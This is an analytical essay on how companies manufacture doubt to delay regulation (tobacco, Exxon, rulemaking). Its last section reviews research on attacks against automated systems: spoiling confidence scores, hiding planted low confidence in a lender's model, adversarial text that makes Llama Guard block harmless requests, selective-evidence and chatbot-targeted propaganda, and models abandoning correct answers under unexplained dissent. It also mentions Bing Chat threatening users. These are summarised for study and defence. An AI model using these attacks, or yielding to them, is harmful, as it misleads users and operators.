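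In July 2013, after eleven months of deliberation, the government said it would wait to see how the Australian policy worked. Leaked Philip Morris documents show that the company had planned to make "wait and see" central to its campaign. Ulucanlar and colleagues cannot show that the submissions caused the delay, and ministers also expected the companies to sue. Waiting could have been reasonable, because Australia was about to produce the missing evidence on actual smoking. But the government set no date for a decision, and the industry had already argued that differences between markets might make Australia's results a poor guide.

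The government changed course four months later, when members of the House of Lords were about to add plain packs to a bill about children. It asked Cyril Chantler, a paediatrician, to review the evidence by the following spring and answer the narrow question of whether plain packs were likely to improve public health. He reported in April 2014 that they were very likely to bring a modest but important fall in smoking.

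After another, shorter consultation, Parliament approved the regulations in March 2015. They took effect in May 2016, nearly four years after the first consultation closed. The companies sued and lost. The High Court judge gave much of their expert evidence limited weight, partly because it had not been peer reviewed and the experts had ignored the industry's internal documents.

### The American duty to answer

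An American agency that wants to issue a rule normally publishes a proposal, invites written comments and considers them before issuing the final version. Levin writes in the Yale Law Journal Forum that for decades courts looked at an agency's replies to comments when judging whether its rule was arbitrary. In 2015 the Supreme Court went further and described replying as a procedural duty in itself, saying that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments".

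A court can suspend a rule because the agency did not adequately answer a comment. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend a plan to limit ozone pollution that drifts across state borders. Commenters had asked whether the limits would still make sense if some of the 23 states dropped out of the plan, and the majority thought the EPA had probably not given a reasoned answer. The dissenters doubted that anyone had raised that objection clearly. Officials cannot predict which comments a court will treat as significant, so they have reason to answer almost all of them at length.

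EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, a guide by a network that monitors environmental agencies, explains that large environmental organisations, like industry groups, write extensive comments because they can sue.

Much of the staff time that agencies spend replying to comments leads to no change in the rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, summarise Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, and agencies often cited comments from well-funded groups only to reject them. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court.

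Two laws, passed in 1998 and 2000, gave companies more ways to demand checks. The first, named after Senator Richard Shelby, lets people use freedom-of-information requests to obtain data from some federally funded studies that agencies rely on. It followed a dispute over a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to early death. The researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality. Independent scientists reanalysed the data for the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry fund jointly, and in 2000 they broadly confirmed the findings. The second law, the Information Quality Act, requires agencies to examine outsiders' requests to correct information they have published.

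Reed and colleagues warn that companies turn transparency against science when they attack epidemiology for keeping medical records private, because a rule that admits only public data would exclude many health studies. But access to data can also expose a company. Yano could not have exposed the tobacco industry's Japanese study of second-hand smoke without having kept the original data. Letting a trusted scientist examine the data, as in the Harvard case, is different from letting anyone who dislikes a study have it excluded.

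### Have these duties slowed rulemaking?

Many American legal scholars think rulemaking has become slow and rigid, or "ossified". In 1992 Thomas McGarity argued that agencies had to prepare such elaborate records for the courts that they delayed rules, abandoned them or avoided proposing them. Yackee and Yackee (2012) examined this in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, using 2,718 final rules that the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990. The department issued more rules per year after 1975 than before, and it still completed about 88% of those it proposed.

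The rules did take longer. About 90% of those proposed before 1976 were final within a year, compared with 65% of later ones, which took about two years to reach 90%. But only 17 rules in the whole period took five years or more. The average final rule from the National Park Service also grew from 849 words to 4,014, so some of the added time produced fuller explanations for the public.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the problem concerns the hundred or so rules a year with large economic effects. Most rules are uncontroversial, and nobody had expected those to be slow. Pierce also objected that Yackee and Yackee had measured only the time after the published proposal, although an agency that expects a lawsuit does much of its work before then. A study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, by Wagner and two colleagues, found that the agency spent an average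 of four years on a rule before proposing it and a year and a half afterward.

Pierce used that ratio to suggest that most of the Interior Department's rules had really taken six to eight years. That is unconvincing, because a rule about signs in a park needs much less preparation than a limit on toxic emissions. Pierce's main objection is stronger, but Pierce conceded that nobody had systematically measured how long high-stakes rules take across a large sample.

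Other evidence is mixed. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took. Johnson, in *Ossification's Demise*, found that the EPA generally finished rules within 1.5 to 2 years, and that rules under the strictest procedures did not take much longer. But Johnson warns that agencies may be avoiding the procedure for their most contentious rules, which would make the remaining rules look quick.

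Yackee and Yackee's own data give weak evidence that delay is concentrated among the rules people have a reason to fight. From 1974 to 1990, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules within a year, compared with nearly all its other rules. Endangered species rules often involve complex science and strong political opposition. They may also have taken longer just because they are harder to write. An average over thousands of rules can show that the system still works for most of them without showing whether a determined company can stall the one that threatens its product.

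### Comments on AI regulation

Some researchers, pointing to tobacco and fossil fuels, fear that AI companies will control the information their regulators receive. Tran and colleagues tested part of this fear in a November 2026 study. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, leaving out comments shorter than two pages, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. They compared groups of commenters after adjusting for comment length. Companies submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other group.

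Companies' comments cited less technical evidence than those of every other group except individuals. If companies were overwhelming agencies with such evidence, their comments should have cited the most.

| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to companies | Research articles cited, relative to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
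| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Companies | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Companies mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources about three times as often, so the companies may leave legal citations to them.

More than half of all the commenters cited their own work at least once, so companies were not unusual in doing so either. Only ten of the 38 organisations that accounted for 55% of these self-citations were companies. But when companies cited their own research papers, 64% were preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

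Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies can control regulators' information through public comments alone. They also note that AI companies call for "evidence-based policymaking" while supplying less evidence than others, and suggest that the call may be a delaying tactic.

The study is good evidence that companies did not supply most of the research cited in these comments, but weaker evidence on whether they burdened the agencies. Adjusting for length removes much of the effect of volume, and an assertion with no source can take longer to check than one with a footnote. Many of the 40 proposals and requests have not led to regulation, so companies may have had little to delay. Tran and colleagues did not measure how the comments affected regulators, and companies can also reach regulators through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

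They also left out reports attached to the main comment. In the British consultation, such reports made up 1,071 of the 1,264 pages from British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco International, or about 85%. Only 165 of the American submissions had more than one attachment, so they probably missed few cases of this kind. But a few submitters can produce a large volume of evidence, as in Britain, where just four companies produced the 1,521 pages.

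## Telling manufactured doubt from honest doubt

Some honest doubters will look hired, and their objections may be right. Officials who cannot check every objection may therefore dismiss valid ones if they ignore everyone who looks hired.

American health officials neglected honest doubters in 1976, as Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. That January a flu strain resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Several theories about how flu recurs pointed to an epidemic the following winter. One member of a federal vaccine committee suggested making a vaccine and storing it until a clearer signal appeared, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. A British team injected six volunteers with the virus, saw only minor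 symptoms in four of them, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. The government vaccinated about 40 million people anyway. The epidemic never came, and the government suspended the programme in December after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. The committee's mistake was leaving the main alternative out of its discussion.

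A sign of bad faith is useful only if hired doubters show it much more often than honest ones, and even then most of the people who show it may be honest. If 10 of every 100 objectors to a rule are hired, and a sign appears in 80% of hired objectors and 20% of honest ones, it will pick out 8 hired objectors and 18 honest ones. An official who dismissed all 26 would be wrong about 18 of them. If a second, independent sign were just as reliable, about 64% of the people showing both would be hired.

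Even a perfect test of motive would not show whether an objection is correct. The psychologists who accused Herbert Needleman of misconduct had worked for companies in a lawsuit over lead, but his paper did contain errors.

### Private knowledge: Exxon's forecasts

The most convincing sign of manufactured doubt is a contradiction between a company's internal documents and its public statements. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes measured one in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists and found 16 global temperature forecasts, in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Exxon scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the forecasts, and the other four came from outside research.

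Supran and colleagues compared the warming trend in each forecast with the trend observed from its publication to 2019, or to the forecast's last year if that was earlier. They counted a forecast as accurate if the difference was within the range that chance and the model's stated uncertainty could explain. By this test, 10 of the 16 forecasts (63%) were accurate. Some graphs contained several forecasts for different levels of carbon dioxide, and counting each graph or table once gives 10 of 12 (83%). Adjusting for the difference between forecast and actual greenhouse gas levels gives 75% by either count.

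The forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matches independent forecasts from the same period. Supran and colleagues also scored each forecast's skill, with 100% for a perfect match and 0% for a forecast no better than predicting no warming. Exxon's own models averaged 72%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

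Exxon publicly called climate forecasts unreliable, though its own scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote in 2000 that there was not "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". In 2007 the company's website still said it was "very difficult to determine objectively" how much people had contributed to recent climate changes.

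According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran thought the results ended ExxonMobil's claim that its critics had falsely accused it. But accuracy measured in 2019 does not show how confident anyone was in 1982, since a scientist can make a good forecast and still doubt it. An earlier study by Supran and Oreskes provides better evidence of insincerity. It found that Exxon overwhelmingly accepted in its internal documents and scientific papers that people were warming the planet, while most public statements by Mobil and ExxonMobil on the subject promoted doubt.

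Exxon's scientists published some of their warming forecasts, and academics and governments published similar ones, so officials in the 1980s could have known how much warming to expect without seeing Exxon's files. But they could not have known that Exxon's own scientists agreed with the outsiders, and that the company's public doubts therefore deserved almost no weight.

This sign's main weakness is that it usually appears too late. Journalists found the Exxon memos in 2015, and the tobacco companies' papers became public in the 1990s. A company can also avoid creating such evidence, as J. K. Wells advised British American Tobacco to do. The sign also misses companies that mislead with true statements, as DuPont did in 1979 when it said, correctly, that nobody had detected ozone depletion.

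### Funding, standards and repetition

Undisclosed funding is easier to discover than what someone privately knows, and it shows how much weight their conclusion deserves. Passive smoking is harmful, but 94% of reviews by people with tobacco ties concluded that it was harmless. Had it been harmless, at most 100% of their reviews could have said so, which means their conclusion was at most 1.06 times as likely if passive smoking was harmless as if it was harmful. It was therefore almost no evidence of harmlessness. Other reviewers reached the same conclusion 13% of the time, so from one of them it could have had a Bayes factor of up to about 7.5 in favour of harmlessness.

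This calculation requires readers to know who paid, and most of the reviews did not disclose their funding. It also does not justify treating a paid reviewer's verdict as evidence of the opposite. Wilhelm Hueper took tobacco money and was right that asbestos causes lung cancer, and the Health Effects Institute, which car makers help to fund, confirmed the Harvard study of fine particles.

Officials should apply the same test to people who accuse companies. Supran and colleagues had a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund, and two of them had advised on climate lawsuits and supported campaigns for investors to sell fossil fuel shares. They disclosed their work on the lawsuits and campaigns, and anyone can check their arithmetic against the documents.

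Another proposed sign of manufactured doubt is a standard of proof that rises whenever someone meets it. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later broke with the company, called a demand for scientific proof "usually the first reaction of the guilty". But the physician Touart, who wanted leaded petrol kept off the market in 1925, also demanded conclusive proof that it was safe. A rising standard is a better sign of manufactured doubt than a high one. Cigarette companies rejected studies of plain packs for lacking evidence from actual use, and discounted such evidence in advance when Australia was about to provide it. By contrast, DuPont resisted regulation of CFCs for years, but after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, it decided to honour its pledge to stop making them.

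Robert Kehoe never said what evidence would meet his standard for leaded petrol, so he never had to raise it. Honest people can raise their standards for good reasons. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Researchers later found that the way it causes cancer in rats seems not to apply to people, so anyone who had begun asking for more than rat studies was right to do so.

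Repeating a refuted objection also looks like bad faith, but officials can be wrong about what has been refuted. After the 1926 report on leaded petrol, anyone who repeated Yandell Henderson's warning, which was correct, seemed to be ignoring the experts.

Sincere people also repeat objections that are wrong. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Large studies found no link, and in 2004 ten of his co-authors withdrew their support for the finding. Parents who went on worrying were not working for anyone. So it is more useful to ask whether people who repeat an objection respond to the evidence against it. Someone who does may still be wrong, but gives officials something new to check.

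### How often alarms are false

Companies often defend their doubts by pointing to past false alarms. If regulators have frequently restricted harmless products, demands for more evidence deserve more sympathy.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to count regulatory false alarms. The European Environment Agency's chapter gives the full list. They searched books and papers for claims of overregulation and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave them 88 cases, most of them from four critics of regulation. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm if officials had regulated a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

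| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk created another risk | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the swine flu vaccination, the saccharin label, the US government's decision in 1971 to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned, and its reluctance to allow food to be irradiated to kill germs. The risks they judged real include ozone depletion, global warming and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. Critics had called all three false alarms, and all three feature in the campaigns described here.

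The review is good evidence that people who allege false alarms are often mistaken. It does not show how often regulators are mistaken, because its 88 cases are allegations of false alarms, not a sample of regulations. Four of the 88 cases (4.5%) proved to be false alarms. Those four are 12.5% of the 32 cases where the danger proved either real or absent. Another 32 cases are unsettled, and if all of them turned out to be false alarms, the total would be 36 out of 88, or 41%.

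Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, disputes the count of four false alarms. Cox argues that Hansen and colleagues classified many highly uncertain risks as real without evidence of harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could hide false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that false alarms are few.

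The review concludes that fear of false alarms should not prevent warranted precautions. But it suggests that false alarms may be rare because regulators already work hard to avoid them. If so, regulators who acted on weaker evidence would raise more false alarms, and the review's findings can't be used to estimate how many more.

The harm and expense of the four varied widely. Hansen and Tickner think the delay in irradiating food did consumers little harm because better hygiene could achieve the same result. The swine flu programme cost the federal government over $100 million and led to more than 4,100 lawsuits, on which the government paid out $83 million.

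### When dissent does harm

Philosophers of science have looked for a test of harmful dissent that does not depend on spotting liars. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, base theirs on inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a product is harmful, accepting it wrongly hurts the producer and rejecting it wrongly hurts the public. They argue that dissent damages science if four conditions hold together:

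- wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences
- the dissenting research violates established standards
- the research avoids risks to producers at the public's expense
- the risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people

The tobacco case fits these conditions best. The industry's Japanese study of second-hand smoke left out unfavourable data, and the people who breathed the smoke did not share in the profits. The climate case fits less completely, because the Oregon Petition and the accusations against Ben Santer were not research.

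Biddle and Leuschner's conditions fit leaded petrol and ozone badly. Kehoe's research had serious flaws, but for forty years he largely set the standards in his field. DuPont could cite the National Academy of Sciences, whose own committee had accepted a delay of up to two years. Biddle and Leuschner claim only that their conditions are sufficient, so these cases do not refute them, but an official who relied on the test would have missed two of the four campaigns.

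The test protects honest dissenters. Clair Patterson challenged the accepted view of lead in 1965, and the six-volunteer flu study cast doubt on the need for mass vaccination, but neither case involved putting a producer's interests ahead of the public's.

In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that targeting dissent as an obstacle to policy is "misguided and dangerous." It is dangerous because efforts to discredit bad dissenters can also frighten off good ones. It is misguided because agreement among scientists does not determine what a government should do. People can accept the same facts and still disagree about how much risk is tolerable or who should pay to reduce it. They think officials should argue openly about those values instead of waiting for dissent to disappear.

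The ozone and leaded petrol cases support them strongly, because governments acted in both while experts still disagreed. The climate case supports them too, since correcting people's beliefs about the consensus barely changed their support for action.

Tobacco is the hardest case for de Melo-Martín and Intemann's argument. Smokers deciding whether to quit needed an answer to a factual question, whether cigarettes were killing them. A government could have acted without a scientific consensus, but the law requiring warning labels came after the Surgeon General's report had provided one. Exposing a hired dissenter also need not silence anyone, since the tobacco companies' scientists could have published the same papers with their funding printed at the top.

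The philosopher Miller (2021) replied to de Melo-Martín and Intemann with three conditions for inappropriate dissent: the dissent has politically illegitimate origins, it distributes the risks of error unjustly, and it uses a standard of proof outside the accepted range. The tobacco industry's demand that regulators ignore relative risks of two or less fits the last condition well. Kehoe's demand in 1925 does not clearly fit, because no accepted range existed yet for slow poisoning of the public. Miller also suggests that officials ask what best explains a disagreement, such as a real gap in the evidence or a company's money.

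*On epistemically detrimental dissent* argues that the two essential ingredients of harmful dissent are skewed science and effective publicity, and that hidden motives and severe consequences are neither necessary nor sufficient. This account covers both tobacco and the vaccine scare, in which a weak study spread widely. It also means that officials can look for skewed results and judge their influence without proving anyone's intent.

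### The dispute over evidence and AI

People now cite tobacco and fossil fuels in arguments over how to regulate artificial intelligence. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. He wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had argued that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

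*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that policy needs evidence but argues that requiring too much of it before regulating makes it harder to get. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened.

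They therefore distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how developers work, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone the first kind, but it is a reason to adopt the second kind now, because those rules produce evidence.

The earlier example of waiting a year for research shows when this argument works. Restricting cost 10 and waiting cost 12 − 8q, where q is the chance of an answer, so an agency that put q at 0.1 would restrict at once. If a reporting rule raises q to 0.5, waiting costs only 8, and the rule is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 2. A rule that raises q only to 0.2 would not help, because the agency would still restrict. Casper and colleagues regard the extra paperwork as a negligible burden, but they don't estimate how much any of their 15 proposed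 measures would teach regulators.

The best argument on the other side is that the evidence about AI is weaker than it was in the precedents. When tobacco companies demanded more proof after 1964, the Surgeon General's committee had already reached its conclusion. The most serious forecasts about AI concern events that have not happened, and experts disagree about how likely they are. Swine flu may be a closer precedent than tobacco, because officials acted on a plausible forecast of a catastrophe and their remedy did harm. Early rules could also lock in poor measures of danger, such as the amount of computing power used in training, or burden small companies more than large ones. The investor Martin Casado argues that new rules should wait until researchers know AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

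The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that putting a probability on catastrophe from highly capable AI is meaningless, because there are no past cases to calibrate it. If they are right, officials face ambiguity, and declining to name a probability does not make their decision neutral, because it still depends on how they handle that ambiguity. Under the inertia rule, they would let developers continue, because that is the status quo. Under the maxmin rule, they would compare the worst case for AI with the worst case for restricting it.

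Casper and colleagues present three quotations calling for more evidence and ask readers to guess which came from the AI debate. They come from a doctor defending tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic in 1990 and members of Congress discussing AI in 2024. The quotations are similar, but this is weak evidence of bad faith because honest sceptics ask for evidence in the same words.

Casper and colleagues' complaint about disclosure is more substantial. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published by seventeen researchers in 2024, said that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers make strong commitments. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had industry positions that the article did not list, including a vice-president at Meta and founders of AI companies. A note added later said that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not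 specify them. Casper and colleagues also call the article's four milestones for researchers and policymakers too vague for anyone to know when they have been met, a problem that Kehoe's offer shared.

Several of the same researchers then worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues count forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, alongside harms that have already occurred. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. They cite the tobacco companies and Exxon to argue for independent checks, but say they do not assume that AI companies have the same motives, since many have called for transparency and published safety plans.

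The report also describes AI companies publishing unwelcome findings about their own products. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Exxon, by contrast, publicly cast doubt on its own scientists' forecasts. But in a 2024 index of openness, major AI developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing how their models affect society.

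Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the veto, and even since their own draft three months earlier. Honest critics should acknowledge new evidence in this way. Bommasani and colleagues recommended reporting requirements, outside assessments and protection for whistleblowers, much as Casper and colleagues had, but they warned more about burdens on start-ups and duplicate requirements across jurisdictions. They took no position on any particular bill. Neither group shows how much evidence would justify restricting what a model may do, and people who agree about the tobacco industry's conduct can honestly disagree on that question.

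## Cautious automated systems as targets

The fraud filter in the earlier example blocks a transfer only if it puts the chance of fraud above 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. A transfer that would score 0.93 has odds of about 13 to 1, so a fraudster can get it through with reassuring evidence that has a Bayes factor of only about 1.5. The filter would still put the chance of fraud at almost 0.9.

Each of the five tactics has a counterpart in how such systems work. In the table, "measured" means experiments have produced the effect in AI models, "partly tested" means they have produced only part of it, and "inferred" means the match rests mainly on argument.

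| Tactic | Feature of the system | What an attacker would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding a higher standard of proof | The confidence it needs to act | Lower its confidence, since the threshold is fixed | Measured |
| Showing only favourable results | The sample of evidence it sees | Supply true but one-sided material | Partly tested |
| Making experts look divided | How it counts sources | Add a dissenter | Partly tested |
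| Asking to wait for more research | Its option to defer | Push cases to the default or to a human | Partly tested |
| Submitting more than anyone can check | Its limit on time or cost | Use up the limit | Inferred |

### Spoiling the confidence score

The operator usually sets the threshold, so an outsider cannot raise it by argument, the way the tobacco industry tried to with its proposed minimum relative risk of 2. But an outsider may be able to change the score that the system compares with the threshold.

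Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, tested this on four models that answer questions about pictures. They altered each picture slightly, by at most 8 steps out of 255 in any colour value, and rejected any alteration that changed the model's answer at all. They compared seven ways of estimating the model's confidence before and after the alteration. A useful estimate gives right answers higher scores than wrong ones. With the unaltered pictures, a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 72% to 83% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

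After the alterations, the figure was 9% or less if the attacker knew which answers were right, so the scores had become a good guide to which answers were wrong. An attacker who did not know could still lower the high scores and raise the low ones, which reduced the figure to between 26% and 46% for the two methods tested this way.

Operators use such scores to decide which answers to accept and which to refer to a person. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set up a gate that let through 10% of wrong answers under normal conditions. Under attack, it let through as many as 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously stopped, and the system became less accurate than one that accepted everything. The attacker needed full access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial systems but always have for downloadable models.

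The operator of an automated system may itself gain from doubt. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without visibly refusing them. The lender trains its model to make correct predictions about those people with low confidence. The model might, for instance, give the right answer a probability of 0.55 and the wrong one 0.45. An accuracy check would find no problem, but if automatic decisions required a confidence of 0.9, all these applicants would go to a slow manual review, and regulators would see few refusals.

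Rabanser and colleagues built such models and found they could lower confidence in whichever cases they chose while keeping accuracy high. The lender would be in much the same position as Ethyl and General Motors, which paid for Kehoe's laboratory while it judged whether leaded petrol was dangerous. But the lender would have one weakness that the laboratory did not, because an auditor with suitable test cases could notice that answers given with 55% confidence were nearly always right.

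Some automated systems block a case when they are unsure. A chatbot's safety filter, for example, blocks requests that look dangerous, so someone who wants to stop people using the chatbot gains by making harmless requests look dangerous.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) describes such an attack on Llama Guard 3, a filter that Meta publishes for others to use. Adding a harmless-looking text of about 30 characters to harmless requests made the filter block more than 97% of them. In another experiment, a ChatGPT model retrained on only 20 chosen examples refused 78% of requests. A real attacker would need some way to tamper with users' requests or with the model's training, which is harder than sending a regulator a misleading study.

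### Choosing what the system reads

In the simulation by Weatherall and colleagues, a propagandist misled policymakers using only genuine results. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a similar experiment on AI agents. The attack searches a pool of evidence and builds a narrative from what it finds. After reading such material, six small open models reported an average belief of 0.55, ranging from 0.39 to 0.76. The models had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems, and the experiment measured their beliefs, not how they would act on them.

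*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) suggests why selective evidence might work on language models. When the models received only part of the evidence for an answer, their confidence rose in much the same pattern as when they received all of it, though by less. When the evidence was unreliable, their confidence did not properly reflect that. The policymakers in the simulation had the same weakness because they took each result at face value.

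The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which tracks disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people. The Decoder reports that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

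The next month NewsGuard, which rates news sources, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that 33% of the answers repeated the false claims. Many people took this as proof that propagandists had learned to "groom" AI models by publishing text for them to absorb.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* found much less. On 22 April 2025 its researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions, each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network. Only four answers cited the network in support of a false claim. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

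Almost all the citations came in answers to very specific questions on topics that few pages outside the network covered, such as biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers call these gaps "data voids" and conclude that a shortage of good information explains the citations better than deliberate manipulation does.

Both explanations can be true, because a propagandist can fill a gap on purpose. Lawfare describes false stories that spread through fringe websites until AI systems searching the web picked them up, and the researchers accept that someone could create a data void artificially. Their test was small, and it cannot show whether the network's text has influenced models through their training, since a chatbot that cites a page has usually found it by searching. The two tests together suggest that the network has had little effect on answers to ordinary questions and some effect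 on answers to obscure ones.

Only about ten answers, about a third of those that cited the network, presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". They did not endorse the false claim, but they made a settled question look open, which is the aim of a doubt campaign.

### When an expert disagrees

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI agent acts, defers or leaves things as they are after being told that scientists are divided. In a related design, *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) asks a model to judge a scientific claim, such as that artificial sweeteners disrupt the metabolism, then presents a conflicting claim while varying the authority and evidence behind it. The model then gives its position again and says how confident it is. This measures the model's opinion after one conflicting claim, but doesn't test what it would decide when a field is divided.

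*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) comes closest to testing how doubt affects a model's decisions. Tang and Lin gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and contract law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant, a specialist in the field, disagreed but gave no reason. Every model became less accurate, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

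Tang and Lin worked out when changing answers makes a model more accurate. If a model starts with accuracy a, then corrects a share b of its wrong answers and replaces a share h of its right ones with wrong ones, its accuracy changes by (1 − a)b − ah. For a model that is right 90% of the time to break even, b must therefore be nine times h.

In a version where the specialist also gave a short argument, GPT-4o-mini was right 91.8% of the time at first. It then changed 70% of its wrong answers, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points, and 27.7% of its right answers, which lowered it by 25.4 points, for a net fall of almost 20 points.

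How much an unexplained dissent should count depends on how reliable the dissenter is compared with the model. If the model is right with probability a and an independent dissenter is right with probability r, the dissent divides the odds that the model's answer is correct, a/(1 − a), by r/(1 − r). The odds drop below even only if r is greater than a. A model that is right nine times in ten should change its answer only if there is reason to think the dissenter is even more reliable, or if its confidence on that question was already lower than usual.

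The dissenter's credentials also mattered. When Tang and Lin gave two sources the same argument and called one of them a specialist, three models changed their answers more often for the specialist, by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Seitz's title as a former president of the National Academy of Sciences helped the Oregon Petition in a similar way. Adding that the specialist "may be wrong" reduced how often Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answers, from 7.8% to 1.4%.

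Newer models varied widely on a smaller set of 250 questions. When a specialist disagreed without giving reasons, GPT-5.6 lost 8.8 points of accuracy and Grok 4.5 lost 4.8, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed any answers and lost no accuracy. This weakness is therefore not inevitable in language models.

A bad argument can mislead a model more than a contradiction does. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models exercises with a misleading suggestion. Two simpler kinds of suggestion cut their performance by 11% and 7% on average, relative to their normal scores. A wrong justification written by another model cut it by 34%. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers without a suggestion but became highly vulnerable to this kind, while Gemini 3 Flash held up best. Experts hired by tobacco companies to criticise studies of plain packs also relied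 on arguments that resembled ordinary scientific ones.

Sceptical users do not always have this effect. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, collected 135,000 responses from three small open models to questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution, varying how doubtful the user sounded. None of the models shifted to false balance after a single sceptical message. One of them, Llama 3.1, used almost three times as much language asserting the consensus on climate change when the user was strongly sceptical.

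The results were less reassuring in longer conversations. After five increasingly sceptical messages about climate change, Llama stated basic facts less firmly, though it corrected myths more firmly. It also rebutted vaccine myths less strongly when the user was sceptical. A system that passes a one-message test may therefore give way to a persistent user.

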